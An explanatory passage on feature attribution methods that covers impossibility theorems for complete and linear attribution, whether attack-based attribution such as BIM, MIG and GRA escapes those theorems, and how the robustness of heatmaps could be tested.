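*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that users of some attribution methods cannot in general do better than random guessing when they infer how a model behaves near an input, such as whether raising one feature would raise the output. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, when they are applied to reasonably flexible models such as most neural networks. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

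An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the input is 1, the reference is 0, and model A outputs x. Model B's output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly to 1 at x = 1. Integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, even though a small increase in x from the input raises A's output and lowers B's.

Zhu and colleagues say that attack-based methods avoid this problem because they are not linear, and will therefore perform better than random selection. This does not follow, because the theorems show that complete and linear methods can fail but don't cover other methods. For example, a method that ignores the model and scores each pixel by its brightness rank within the image is neither complete nor linear, but it can't do better than guessing about the model.

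Attributions computed from attack steps can be linear. In the first example, the scores for 3x₁ − 2x₂ were 0.6 and 0.4. Two BIM steps on 3x₁ alone give 0.6, and two on −2x₂ alone give 0.4. Linearity holds for any sum of functions that each use a different feature, provided the loss is minus the logit and the number of steps is fixed, because each feature's path then depends only on its own function. It fails with cross-entropy loss because the slope for one feature then depends on the others.

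A better reason to doubt that the theorems apply is that they use a reference fixed in advance and outside the neighbourhood of interest, whereas an attack's reference depends on the model and may lie inside the neighbourhood. Even so, attack-based scores can fail at the task Bilodeau and colleagues describe. For the models x and −x, a BIM step of size α gives the feature a score of α in both cases, so the heatmaps are identical even though raising the feature has opposite effects on the two outputs. The direction of the step would distinguish the models, but the heatmap omits it.

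Sign-step scores are more informative about whether the output is sensitive to a feature, because they add up absolute slopes near the image. The same is true of an ordinary saliency map, and Bilodeau and colleagues find that simple gradients are often more reliable than complete and linear methods for such local questions. They recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. For example, a user can test whether the cloud above a truck affects the prediction by replacing the cloud with several patches of clear sky and recording the truck logit each time.

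*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they vary together. The proof requires only the Rashomon property, which roughly means that several models can fit the data about equally well while relying on different features. The theorem therefore applies to nonlinear methods as well.

### Whether the heatmaps are robust

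ABE's listed metrics cover insertion, deletion, infidelity, changes in the model's confidence on image and text inputs, and speed. None compares an image's heatmap before and after an attack, so a higher insertion score from MIG or GRA does not show that the explanation is more robust. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the robustness module as supporting stable attribution under perturbations.

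The AttEXplore++ paper reports a stability test in which changing the random seed hardly affected the average insertion and deletion scores. But averages over 1,000 images can stay the same while individual heatmaps change a lot.

A robustness test would use the same comparisons as for any other attribution method, with the truck logit held nearly constant. An attack-based heatmap has an additional weakness because its reference depends on the image. A slight change to the truck image may send an untargeted attack toward "car" instead of "ship". The heatmap may then change because it contrasts the truck with a different class, even if the truck logit has barely moved. To detect this, the user can record the class at the end of each path and separately compare the heatmaps for images where it stayed the same.
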